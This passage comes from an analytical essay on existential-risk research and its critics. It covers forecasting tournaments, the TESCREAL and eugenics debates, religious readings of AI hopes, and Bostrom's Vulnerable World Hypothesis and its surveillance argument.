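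Estimates vary widely. The astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving this century. Participants in a 2008 conference at Oxford gave a median of 19 per cent for human extinction by 2100. On the forecasting website Metaculus in July 2019, the median for the same event was 1 per cent, but the mean was 8 per cent because a minority gave much higher answers. Rees's estimate isn't directly comparable with the other two, since a collapsed civilisation might recover from its collapse, unlike an extinct species.

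Some of the variation may be unavoidable. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* calls a probability canonical if it stays stable across reasonable scientific frameworks given the same evidence. The probability of an extinction-level asteroid impact is canonical in this sense. The essay accepts the Bayesian view that probabilities can express degrees of belief, but argues that the probabilities of unprecedented catastrophes are not canonical. People who start from different beliefs usually converge as evidence accumulates, but nobody can gather repeated observations of human extinction. The review *Extinction of the human species* similarly finds "deep uncertainty" here, because extinction would require something that has been either extremely rare or unprecedented.

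The Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to found, made the most thorough attempt to get people to agree. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Of these, 80 were experts, some on particular hazards and some on existential risk in general, and 89 were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting short-term events. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams of their own kind, joined mixed teams, and finally read the arguments of another team. The organisers paid for persuasive reasoning as well as for accuracy. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall to fewer than 5,000 people. The median forecasts for 2100 were:

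| | Catastrophe: experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Extinction: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 2.1% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.07% |
| Any cause | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |

Months of argument barely narrowed the gap between the two groups. Their estimates differ by a factor of two for nuclear catastrophe and by a factor of a hundred for extinction from an engineered disease. Both groups ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction. The experts may have given higher estimates because they knew more, or because people who already feared a hazard were more likely to become experts on it.

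In a later project the institute brought together eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics. After weeks of discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. But the two groups gave fairly similar chances, 40 and 30 per cent, of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, so a large part of their disagreement was about timing.

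By 2025 enough of the tournament's short-term questions had been resolved for the institute to check the forecasts. The experts and the superforecasters had been about equally accurate, and accuracy had no clear relation to how much long-term risk a person expected. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given about a 2 per cent chance, and the experts about 9 per cent, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. This is only limited evidence against the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, since a forecaster could misjudge how fast machines would learn mathematics and still be right that they won't kill everyone.

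Other people think the published figures are much too high. A June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether the top estimates might be 50,000 times too high because of the "optimizer's curse". The curse arises when someone picks the largest of many uncertain estimates, since errors have probably inflated it. A correction of that size would turn an estimate of one in ten into one in 500,000.

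### Deciding without reliable odds

Thorstad and the humanities critics agree that Bostrom's expected-value calculation can't justify putting existential risk ahead of poverty or injustice. They give different reasons, and accepting the humanities critics' reason can weaken Thorstad's. His objection is strongest if the risk is as high as Ord thinks and stays that high. Someone persuaded by Schuster and Woods that the high estimates are rhetoric may conclude that humanity is fairly safe. In Thorstad's model, a safer humanity has a longer future, so lowering its risk by a fixed amount, such as one percentage point, is worth more. A critic can still present the two objections as alternatives, asking those who think the risk is high why it will fall, and those who think it is low how anyone knows that.

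The critics also disagree about what to do next. Thorstad would correct the calculation and use the result to compare existential risk with other causes. Schuster and Woods would rather focus on institutions and on damage already under way, and *Endgame Philosophy* objects to Bostrom's view that such work would do little against most of the disasters he describes. Even so, someone has to divide a budget between flood defences and vaccine stockpiles, and that decision involves judging whether floods or epidemics are more likely. If no one writes down a number, the judgement is still made but is harder to challenge. *Democratising Risk* and other critiques therefore ask who gets to make the assessment.

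Some spending to reduce extinction risk can be judged without counting the vast future or estimating the risk precisely. About eight billion people are alive today, so lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 of them in expectation. American government agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million. If every life were valued at that rate, the reduction would be worth over $80 billion. A $100 million programme said to achieve this would be worth funding even if its supporters had overstated its effect 800-fold. In 2023, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley used similar reasoning to argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. The calculation fails if the programme does nothing or makes matters worse.

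Even listing the possible disasters from AI is difficult. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) contrast AI with medicine. A regulator who worries that a new drug will harm the liver knows what liver damage looks like and how serious it is, and needs to estimate only how often it will occur. Nobody has a comparable list of harms for the most advanced AI systems, and the authors think probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning when the set of outcomes is unknown.

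Carpenter and his colleagues propose to get probability estimates from insurers. Schuster and Woods associate the field's idea of rationality with the probability theory that insurers use, but insurers also have to commit to a figure. Under American law, they already estimate losses from terrorist attacks that have never happened. In 2024, officials gave them a scenario in which a radioactive car bomb goes off at a named street corner in Atlanta, and specified the wind direction and the weight of explosive. Carpenter and his colleagues would have one team write AI scenarios in similar detail and separate underwriters estimate their probabilities and costs, then repeat the exercise so that each round covers some events no one had imagined before.

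The separation between the teams matters because someone who has spent months on a frightening story is poorly placed to judge its likelihood. Detail can also make an implausible story easier to recognise, so the authors expect the process to restrain excessive pessimism as well as complacency. Schuster and Woods complain that speculation has not led to a calculation, and this process would produce one. But the underwriters' figures for an unprecedented event would still be judgements, and setting a price for property damage in Atlanta is very different from estimating the probability that everyone dies.

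## Eugenics, religion and empire in the history of these ideas

Many critics of existential-risk thought question the origins of its ideas rather than its calculations. They trace transhumanism back to eugenics, the hope of uploading minds back to Christian and Gnostic stories of redemption, and plans for settling space back to European empire. Such a history can't refute a theory by itself. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail, but chemists accept the structure because experiments support it.

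A belief's history can still be a reason to check it. A doctor who learns that a drug's manufacturer wrote her dosage table should look at the trials, even though the table may be accurate. The reason is stronger when people hold a belief mainly because it seems obvious. If Europeans came to regard intelligence as the most important human trait partly because this justified their rule over other peoples, the fact that this view seems obvious is poor evidence for it. But if a writer has given separate reasons for a belief, critics still have to answer them.

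In Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, Moynihan, who wrote a history of the idea of human extinction, objects to this "suspicious" way of doing history, which people use to delegitimise present values. He counts critical posthumanism among its recent forms, and prefers to look for cases where people have learnt something. Moynihan has worked with Bostrom's institute, so a suspicious historian could apply the method to him too.

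### Julian Huxley and the word "transhumanism"

The British biologist Julian Huxley gave "transhumanism" its modern meaning in a 1957 essay of that name. He wanted humanity as a whole to transcend itself by realising new possibilities of human nature, while "man" remained man. He was president of the Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. According to an article from the University of Fribourg, he told a symposium in 1962 that civilisation was becoming "dysgenic", meaning that people with worse genes were having more children than others. The article calls him both an ardent eugenicist and the intellectual father of transhumanism.

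By then it was widely known what the Nazis had done in the name of eugenics. Huxley had co-written a book against racial science in 1935, but he still thought societies should influence who had children. Some American states were still sterilising people by force. According to the Fribourg article, California sterilised more than 20,000 people whom officials considered "feeble minded" and repealed its law only in 1979. Oregon repealed its law in 1983.

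Huxley's link to eugenics is well documented, but his link to today's transhumanists is looser. Globaia, which publishes a simplified guide to the ideologies Gebru and Torres criticise, dates the word "transhumanism" to 1957 and the movement to the late 1980s. The movement also has other sources. In 1929 the Marxist physicist J. D. Bernal imagined people living in space with their brains kept alive inside machines, which is closer to what the Extropians wanted than anything in Huxley's essay. Other early sources include the biologist J. B. S. Haldane and the Russian revolutionary Alexander Bogdanov, both socialists.

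The argument made today that adults should be free to take a drug that slows ageing does not depend on Huxley's views about who should have children, or on his use of the word "transhumanism".

### "Dysgenic pressures" and Bostrom's email

Huxley's worry appears in Bostrom's 2002 paper as "dysgenic pressures," which he lists among the crunches. But Bostrom also gives reasons not to worry. IQ scores rose sharply during the twentieth century, parents may soon be able to choose genetic enhancements for their children, and natural selection works so slowly that other developments will probably make the issue irrelevant. *Endgame Philosophy* objects that "dysgenic pressures" is an insider's term that Bostrom uses without reflective analysis, and he doesn't mention its history. But he could delete the entry without changing his definition of existential risk, maxipok or what he says about any other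 hazard. The entry does show how he chose his examples, since he put a eugenic worry that he thought unlikely to matter on his list of existential risks and left out genocide.

Critics read the entry differently after January 2023, when Bostrom published an email he had sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996. He published it after learning that someone was searching the archive for embarrassing material. In the email he wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people, said he believed this, and used a racial slur to describe how others would hear the remark. In his apology he called the email disgusting and said it didn't represent his views, then or now. He added that he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the term, and that he would leave it to others with more relevant knowledge to debate whether genes contribute to differences in ability between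 groups. Many readers thought this last remark spoiled the apology. Oxford investigated and, according to Bostrom, told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

The email matters most where Bostrom asks readers to trust his judgement. He called his estimate of at least a 25 per cent chance of existential disaster a subjective opinion, and what he once believed about race on bad evidence is relevant to how much weight his opinions deserve. The email has no bearing on arguments that readers can check for themselves, such as the multiplication of lives by probabilities, where Thorstad found a mistaken assumption by examining the argument itself.

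### The seven movements

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her research on bias in AI, originally wanted to write about eugenics and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that could do almost any intellectual task. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she and Torres explain that their draft became unmanageable because they had to list several movements every time they mentioned someone like Bostrom. They invented an acronym to save space. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The four less familiar ones are:

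- **Extropianism**, the first organised transhumanist movement, which grew up in the early 1990s around Max More's Extropy Institute.
- **Singularitarianism**, the expectation that an AI will improve itself repeatedly until it is far beyond human understanding.
- **Cosmism**, which adds the settlement of space and the re-engineering of the universe. The paper deals with the modern version promoted by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, which has forerunners in nineteenth-century Russia.
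- **Rationalism**, the community around Eliezer Yudkowsky that tries to improve how people reason. It has little to do with the older philosophical school of that name.

Gebru and Torres published the paper in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. Jaiswal (2025) summarises it in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

1. Eugenics came in two waves. The first, which began with Francis Galton, encouraged people with "desirable" traits to have children and tried to stop others from having any. The second followed advances in genetic engineering and aims to improve people within a single generation.
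2. First-wave eugenicists developed transhumanism, and its modern form belongs to the second wave.
3. The other six movements are closely tied to transhumanism and share many members and donors with it.
4. All seven expect either paradise or doom, now usually from AGI. Discriminatory attitudes are also common among their members, including a preoccupation with IQ and support for Charles Murray, an American writer whom Gebru and Torres regard as a scientific racist.
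5. People from these movements have funded and led much of the work on AGI, so a eugenic ideal is behind the race to build it.
6. A system that is meant to do everything has no defined purpose, so engineers cannot design tests to show what it is safe for. Attempts to build one also use huge amounts of energy and data and exploit workers, and marginalised groups suffer most.
7. Researchers should therefore build systems with a clear and limited purpose.

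Steps six and seven don't depend on the first five. An engineer who has never heard of Galton can ask whether anyone could test a machine with no defined purpose, and the answer will depend on the methods available. A reader could also accept the whole history and still think such tests are possible.

The earlier steps are about motives, and the third is the weakest. Effective altruism was inspired largely by Peter Singer's writing on famine relief in the 1970s, and its first organisations mostly raised money for poor countries. Gebru partly concedes this in the Truthdig discussion, saying that the "REAL" half of the acronym doesn't have to be transhumanist. She suggests that the wish to maximise some kind of utility unites all seven movements instead. Torres replies that utilitarianism has had a huge influence on them, but that people can be transhumanists, effective altruists or even longtermists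 without being utilitarians. That leaves overlapping friendships, institutions and donors as the link between the movements. These ties are good evidence of influence, but they can't show that any particular member holds a eugenic view.

The fifth step also has a simpler alternative. A company might pursue AGI because its investors expect to become very rich, even if they have no opinion about cosmism. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the page on which Gebru's institute presents the paper, instead explains AGI's rise as a dominant goal in AI by saying that the motivation for it has eugenic roots. According to Jaiswal, the paper accepts that many people who work on AGI don't share these ideologies, and claims only that the ideologies drive the race.

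### Replies to TESCREAL

James Hughes, who runs the IEET, and the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh published an early reply, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They object that the acronym TESCREAL joins philosophies with incompatible tenets and ignores left-wing futurism. Hughes had advocated social-democratic transhumanism long before this dispute, and in 2014 a group of futurists in Paris wrote a declaration linking enhancement to reproductive and disability rights. Hughes and Sennesh returned to the subject on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), where they also discussed the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and what might replace it.

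Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, finds the term useful up to a point. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop because he expects it to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays AI is condemning sick children to death. They disagree sharply about policy, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future and that humanity's descendants should spread to other stars. Brennan compares this to American politics, where Republicans and Democrats both accept elections and free speech, and a foreigner would need a name for that shared background. But Brennan thinks Torres mistakes the premises of a conversation for the beliefs of everyone in it. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

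The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* goes further, arguing that anyone can discredit any view by grouping it with bad ones, as people do when they attack moderate Muslims by talking about extremists. This criticism is right about the form of argument, but the grouping here isn't arbitrary. Someone who knew that Bostrom had been an Extropian in the 1990s could have guessed quite a lot about his later work.

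The theologian Dürr, in *Transhumanism*, calls the movement eugenics for the digital age, and Torres says that people uncontroversially regard it as "liberal eugenics". Transhumanists' most important reply is that eugenics was monstrous because governments sterilised and killed people, whereas they want individuals to choose for themselves. This difference is enormous, but it doesn't refute the comparison. The first wave of eugenics also had a voluntary side, such as the American fairs that gave prizes to "fitter families" in the 1920s. Individual choices can also produce a pattern that nobody ordered. Denmark has offered all pregnant women screening for Down's syndrome since 2004, and the great majority of those who receive a diagnosis choose an abortion. People disagree about whether that is a success for free choice or a loss, and the absence of coercion doesn't settle the question.

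The comparison with eugenics fits some technologies better than others. Parents who choose among embryos according to predicted intelligence, using predictions that American companies now sell, are judging who should be born, while a woman who takes a drug to improve her own memory is not. Critics of embryo selection can therefore learn from the history of eugenics, particularly from how confidently earlier scientists misjudged which traits were hereditary. That history has very little bearing on a cure for ageing, and none on whether an engineered virus could kill everyone.

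### Torres's change of side

*Calamity Theory* (2021) treats Torres as a member of the field it attacks, and criticises Torres's definition of existential risk and proposals for dealing with dangerous individuals. The same year, Torres published two widely read essays against longtermism, and has since become one of the movement's best-known opponents.

This was Torres's second change of mind. In an interview with R. U. Sirius (*TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*), Torres says that transhumanism at first seemed objectionable, and that a critique of it was Torres's second published paper. Torres then spent many years in the longtermist community, and told Truthdig that the racism, ableism and other prejudices there came as an unpleasant surprise, partly because Torres had been oblivious.

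As a former member, Torres knows the people and the documents well, and an outsider would have found the TESCREAL paper much harder to write. Dismissing Torres as embittered, as some defenders do, is also an argument from origins, and a particularly weak one. Brennan's criticism is better because it is about substance. Torres has called for a halt to further technological innovation, and Brennan asks what would happen to premature babies and others who depend on machines to stay alive.

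### Redemption and extinction

Gnosticism is a modern name for a group of ancient religious movements. Many of their followers believed that a lesser god had made the material world and that secret knowledge could free the spirit from it. Mind uploading resembles this idea. *Endgame Philosophy* mentions Gnosticism and the Christian story of redemption, and says transhumanists fall back on old patterns of religious thought when they hope to move the mind out of the body and into AI. Schuster and Woods add that this isn't the focus of their book, and they don't develop it.

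Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, had developed this idea in 2008 under the name "Apocalyptic AI". An essay for the Social Science Research Council describes his reading of Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who both predict a paradise in which machines perfect human life. In the AI stories the essay discusses, a period of upheaval has to come before the paradise, as it does in many Jewish and Christian texts about the end of the world.

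Nikolai Fyodorov, the founder of Russian Cosmism, took the idea of resurrection directly from his religion. He was a devout Orthodox Christian who believed that science should literally resurrect everyone who had ever died, and that people would then need other planets to live on. For most later writers, critics can point only to similarities with religious stories, which are easy to find. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same method to Gebru and Torres. It argues that their talk of secular prophets echoes twentieth-century theological disputes about postmillennialism, the belief that Christ will return only after a long golden age on Earth. If a religious origin discredited an idea, it would count against both sides.

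In 1949 Karl Löwith claimed that the modern belief in progress was a secular version of the Christian hope of salvation. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1966 that modern thinkers had inherited some of Christianity's questions, such as where history is heading, but had tried to answer them in a new way. Blumenberg's distinction helps in reading Bostrom, who asks a question that churches used to answer, but whose answer depends on claims about technology that could turn out to be false.

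Moynihan's history supports Blumenberg's side of the argument. For most of Western history, Moynihan says, people assumed that value couldn't disappear from the universe. Aristotle thought that every art and science had probably been perfected and lost infinitely often. Many educated people believed that other planets were inhabited, and Kant was ready to bet everything he owned that at least one of the visible planets was. On these views, the end of humanity would have been no great loss to the universe, and a good God wouldn't have permitted a great loss anyway. People began to doubt that value was safe once fossils showed that whole species had vanished and geologists discovered how long the Earth had existed without humans. Probability theory later let them reason about events that had never happened.

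Moynihan describes extinction as almost the opposite of an apocalypse: "Where apocalypse secures a sense of an ending, extinction anticipates the ending of sense." The word "apocalypse" comes from the Greek for "unveiling". In an apocalypse, the world is judged according to a plan, and the saved go on living somewhere else. Extinction would have no purpose and no survivors, and the rest of the universe would continue as before.

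People can also try to prevent a nuclear war, whereas believers usually can't prevent a divine judgement. In Geraci's pattern, the upheaval prepares the way for paradise. Existential-risk writers instead treat paradise and catastrophe as alternatives, and in Bostrom's scheme a catastrophe would mean that paradise never comes.

Moynihan's argument answers the claim that fear of extinction is disguised religion, but the hope of a posthuman paradise could still owe a lot to ideas of heaven. Brennan replies that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister about it. That seems right, but the religious comparison can still help identify unexamined premises. Many people find it natural to say that an uploaded person would "move" into the computer, perhaps because they grew up with the idea of a soul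 that can leave the body. Without that idea, it is at least as natural to say that the computer would hold a copy and the original would be dead. Defenders of uploading therefore need an argument that the person would survive.

### "White Crisis" and the settlement of space

Syed Mustafa Ali, who teaches computing at the Open University, thinks Geraci noticed the role of religion in these stories but overlooked race. In *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk”* (2019), he connects the fear of AI with "White Crisis", a modern anxiety among white people about losing their dominance, which he traces to premodern religion. Lothrop Stoddard's *The Rising Tide of Color Against White World-Supremacy* (1920) is a notorious expression of this anxiety. Ali argues that apocalyptic AI, existential risk and White Crisis are entangled, and that they work as a strategy, "perhaps merely rhetorical", for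 keeping white people in power when others challenge them. He extends the analysis in *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology* (2024), where he calls the risk itself "purported".

Ali's claim that worry about AI helps to preserve white dominance is hard to test. In March 2024, leading Chinese computer scientists met Western colleagues in Beijing and signed a joint statement about catastrophic risks from AI. This might count against the claim, since people outside the West would have reason to reject an idea that helped to preserve white dominance. Ali could reply that an idea can serve white interests whoever believes it. He may be right, but his claim would then be about the idea's effects, and he would have to show who gains power from it and how. Even a complete account of those effects wouldn't establish whether the danger is real.

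*Whose Safety?* (2026) applies these criticisms to the field of AI safety. Drawing on Gebru and Torres and on Sylvia Wynter, it argues that the promise to liberate all of humanity relies on a conception of "Man" that leaves out Black people. This version is more useful because people can test part of it. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Gebru measured how well three commercial programs recognised the sex of people in photographs. The programs were wrong about up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Results like these show that companies were selling products that worked badly for Black women, whether or not one accepts a theory about the field's origins.

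Critics make the charge of colonialism most directly when they write about space. Schuster and Woods write that some libertarian transhumanists have quietly supported "white escapism", though they name nobody in the passage. In *Muskian Futurism*, Ranger and Ranger (2025) describe the ideas around Elon Musk as a mixture of futurism, cyber-libertarianism, anti-democratic "neo-reaction", white supremacism and self-interest.

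As far as anyone knows, Mars has no inhabitants, so settling it wouldn't kill or dispossess native peoples as European colonisation of the Americas did, but other features of colonialism could recur. Settlers who depended on one company for air would be in a worse position than most colonial labourers. In 2020 Musk's satellite internet company declared in its terms of service that Mars was a "free planet" over which no government on Earth has authority, which is hard to reconcile with the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. These are good reasons to worry about who would govern a settlement, but not to think extinction matters less, since Bostrom's most cautious estimate of future lives assumes that nobody ever leaves the Earth.

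### Becker's *More Everything Forever*

Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, takes up many of these themes in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that technology billionaires share an "ideology of technological salvation" that reduces every problem to one technology can solve, justifies endless growth and promises escape from ordinary limits, including death. Becker discusses how eugenics and religion influenced the ideology, but spends much of the book asking whether its promises are physically possible.

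His strongest argument is about Mars, which has poisonous soil, hardly any air and dangerous levels of radiation. He points out that Earth was a better place to live even just after the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, so a refuge on Mars would be poor insurance against disaster here for a very long time. He also attacks the idea that growth can continue indefinitely if people move into space. Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts. If that grew by 2 per cent a year, it would exceed the Sun's entire output in roughly 1,500 years.

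Jennifer Szalai praised Becker's book in *The New York Times* as smart and readable. It has been less persuasive to people who already worry about AI, because a reader can agree that cities on Mars and digital immortality are fantasies and still think that a powerful machine could be dangerous. Becker doubts this too, and a few months later he harshly reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *The Atlantic*. But his evidence about Mars doesn't support that doubt, so he needs a separate argument about what AI systems can do, and the evidence on that question has changed much faster than the evidence about Mars.

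## Surveillance, capitalism and who decides

If a virus or a machine could ruin civilisation, somebody would need the power to stop other people from releasing or building it. Critics ask who would hold that power, whom it would serve and who would have agreed to it. Existential-risk writers have written much less about these questions than about the hazards. Bostrom discussed who would hold the power in a 2019 paper, which his critics often cite as proof that the field leans towards authoritarian rule.

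### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one through luck rather than care. He adds that the European inventions behind ocean travel and conquest could count as a black ball for the Indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, who hadn't invented them.

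Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Physicists could not have kept the secret for long, because others would have rediscovered it, and no government could have collected all the glass. Sooner or later extortionists, nihilists and people who wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

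The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves Bostrom's "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably catch every individual who is preparing an attack, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many people are self-interested, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This threshold is well below existential catastrophe.

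He describes four ways in which the world could be vulnerable.

| Scenario | What goes wrong | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people are enough | Preventive policing |
| Safe first strike | Powerful states gain a strong incentive to attack before they are attacked | Global governance |
| Worse global warming | Huge numbers of people each do a little damage because it pays | Global governance, with each state enforcing the rules |
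| Surprising strangelets | An experiment that seemed worth doing has a hidden and disastrous flaw | More caution, within limits |

Bostrom thinks that reducing the number of people who want to cause destruction, an obvious alternative to policing, would achieve little. He estimates that halving the number would remove only 5 or 10 per cent of this kind of risk. Nobody knows whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone, so he treats each power of ten in that range as about equally likely. There are nearly four powers of ten between a million and eight billion, and halving the number of willing destroyers corresponds to less than a third of one.

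Policing would have to be extremely thorough. Bostrom illustrates what this might involve with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones round the neck. Software interprets the recordings and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer" in a "patriot monitoring station", who can question the wearer or send the police. Other people and programs watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom thinks a cost of $140 per person a year may soon be realistic, so monitoring eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year.

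He also expects that after easy nukes had destroyed a few cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. With today's population, that would mean at least 8,000 plotters, and 800,000 innocent people in prison.

### Does Bostrom recommend it?

*Democratising Risk*, a critique by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, calls extreme policing and surveillance Bostrom's "preferred solution". In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) also reads Bostrom's paper as a proposal and adds that Bostrom discusses it without irony or distance.

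Bostrom's paper is more guarded than that. He considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He lists serious dangers of surveillance and world government, such as despots whom nobody can overthrow, and says that he "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments. Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, a popular version of the paper, also denies that its main purpose is to show that the hypothesis is true. Names in Bostrom's story like "freedom tag" and "patriot monitoring station" seem ironic. Grba also writes that the officers order pre-emptive drone strikes, but in the story they send a drone to investigate.

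Cremer and Kemp make a similar mistake about technology. They report that Bostrom considers it "hardly realistic" to stop certain developments. Bostrom says this of ending nearly all inventive activity everywhere, and he then recommends limited restraint, for example on a method of enriching uranium with lasers.

But Bostrom develops the paper's argument for surveillance at length and says almost nothing about the arguments against it, on the grounds that they are well known. He argues that waiting for a clear danger might be fatal, because the warning could come only days or hours ahead, while a working system would take years to build. A state could therefore build the system early and leave it mostly unused. He acknowledges that this would make oppression more likely. He also writes that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, a single superpower becoming dominant enough to impose safety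 on everyone else would be satisfactory in theory.

A box headed "Policy Implications" says that a general ability to handle inventions like easy nukes "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". The claim is conditional, and the next item in the box offers milder measures, such as background checks in some laboratories, but a busy official could easily take the surveillance claim as advice. The popular version, which Cremer and Kemp quote, tells readers with influence over policing or global governance that fundamental changes in those areas "might be the only way to stabilise our civilisation".

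Bostrom makes a case for surveillance but does not conclude that governments should adopt it. He was less cautious in 2002, when he argued that if a country decided to develop a technology that could destroy the biosphere, others should treat the decision as an act of aggression and might have to intervene by force.

### Emergency powers as a danger

*Endgame Philosophy* objects that people who take preventive action create new dangers. Schuster and Woods imagine several powers, each announcing a different emergency and using extrajudicial force against whoever seems to be causing it. In *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, they add that they can hardly imagine any mix of surveillance and benevolent authoritarian rule that would stop every malicious person.

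Cremer and Kemp use the term "Stomp Reflex" for the habit of answering danger by strengthening those already in charge. One of their examples is the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and which became part of the legal basis for a vast surveillance network. Another is the president's sole power to launch nuclear weapons, which the United States established because of the threat of a sudden nuclear war. They also cite a study that found that more people died in natural disasters where governments had greater emergency powers, even after accounting for the size of the disaster. This is suggestive, but countries that give their leaders such powers may differ in other ways that raise the death toll.

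There is also little sign that mass surveillance in the United States has prevented terrorist attacks. In 2014 an official oversight board could not find one case in which the government's bulk collection of telephone records had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. A government can therefore run a surveillance programme for years without being able to show that it works. This programme was much weaker than a camera round every neck, though, so its failure doesn't prove that the stronger version would fail.

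The critics' best argument is that the armed forces, technology companies and powerful states that create many of the worst hazards also control most of the surveillance, and are unlikely to use it on themselves. Bostrom accepts part of this. He notes that the bloodiest wars depended on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their citizens, and thinks stronger control at home could make a "safe first strike" more likely.

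Both sides therefore fear an existential catastrophe, since a permanent tyranny would be one by Bostrom's own definition. They disagree about whether tyranny or mass destruction is more likely, and neither can measure the odds. Schuster and Woods would rather convince everyone to share the planet. If mass destruction became as easy as in Bostrom's story, persuasion would not be enough, because one unconvinced person in a million could still destroy thousands of cities. Persuasion is a much better plan if dangerous materials remain scarce and most of the danger comes from governments.

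### Agent-tool couplings

Before turning against the field, Torres recommended watching for "agent-tool couplings", cases in which a dangerous person or group gets hold of a sufficiently powerful technology. According to *Endgame Philosophy*, the agents that worried Torres included dictators, misanthropists, people who believe that God wants an apocalypse, "ecoterrorists" and "misguided ethicists" who might want to rid the Earth of humans.

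Schuster and Woods ask how anyone would tell a real plotter from a person who only writes or performs apocalyptic things. Patricia MacCormack, for example, welcomes human extinction in print but rejects force. A security service with Torres's list might well open a file on her while missing a plotter in a laboratory who had never published anything. Schuster and Woods fear that anyone with a grudge against humanity would become a legitimate target.

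The objection applies to only half of the idea, because a coupling needs a tool as well as an agent, and governments can guard tools without judging anyone's opinions. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of people owning synthesis machines. Some companies already check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. A misanthrope and a cancer researcher who ordered the same stretch of smallpox DNA would both be refused. The argument for watching everybody becomes strong only when controls on tools fail because the ingredients are everywhere, as glass and batteries are in Bostrom's story.

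### Growth, markets and the firm

In *Endgame Philosophy*, Schuster and Woods also object that the existential-risk field "offers no substantial critique of capitalism", even though an economy that always needs more growth and resources will eventually create a crisis. The field's researchers favour nuclear disarmament but don't call for a movement to defund the military. Schuster and Woods remark that people seem to find it easier to imagine a transformed human condition than an economy without capitalism. In the interview with The Good Robot, Schuster says that capitalism itself raises existential risk by putting everyone in an economically precarious position.

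Bostrom's treatment of "worse global warming" shows what Schuster and Woods mean. He imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a small share of their income, but would devastate civilisation if half the world took it. He suspects a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt that many people. As remedies, he considers making people more altruistic, which he thinks would be difficult, and giving a global authority the power to compel states. He attributes the temptation to the ordinary range of human motives. Schuster and Woods would ask why the harmful action was the profitable one, which depends on laws about property and liability that people can change.

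Cremer and Kemp find a related assumption in Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", the claim that unless development stops, people will eventually obtain all important basic technologies. They respond that during the Industrial Revolution, water mills were at first more reliable and efficient than steam engines, but factory owners chose steam because they could put the engines in towns, where desperate people would work for low wages. If that history is right, the owners' interests determined which technology prevailed. The example is weaker evidence against Bostrom's conjecture itself, since both technologies were built.

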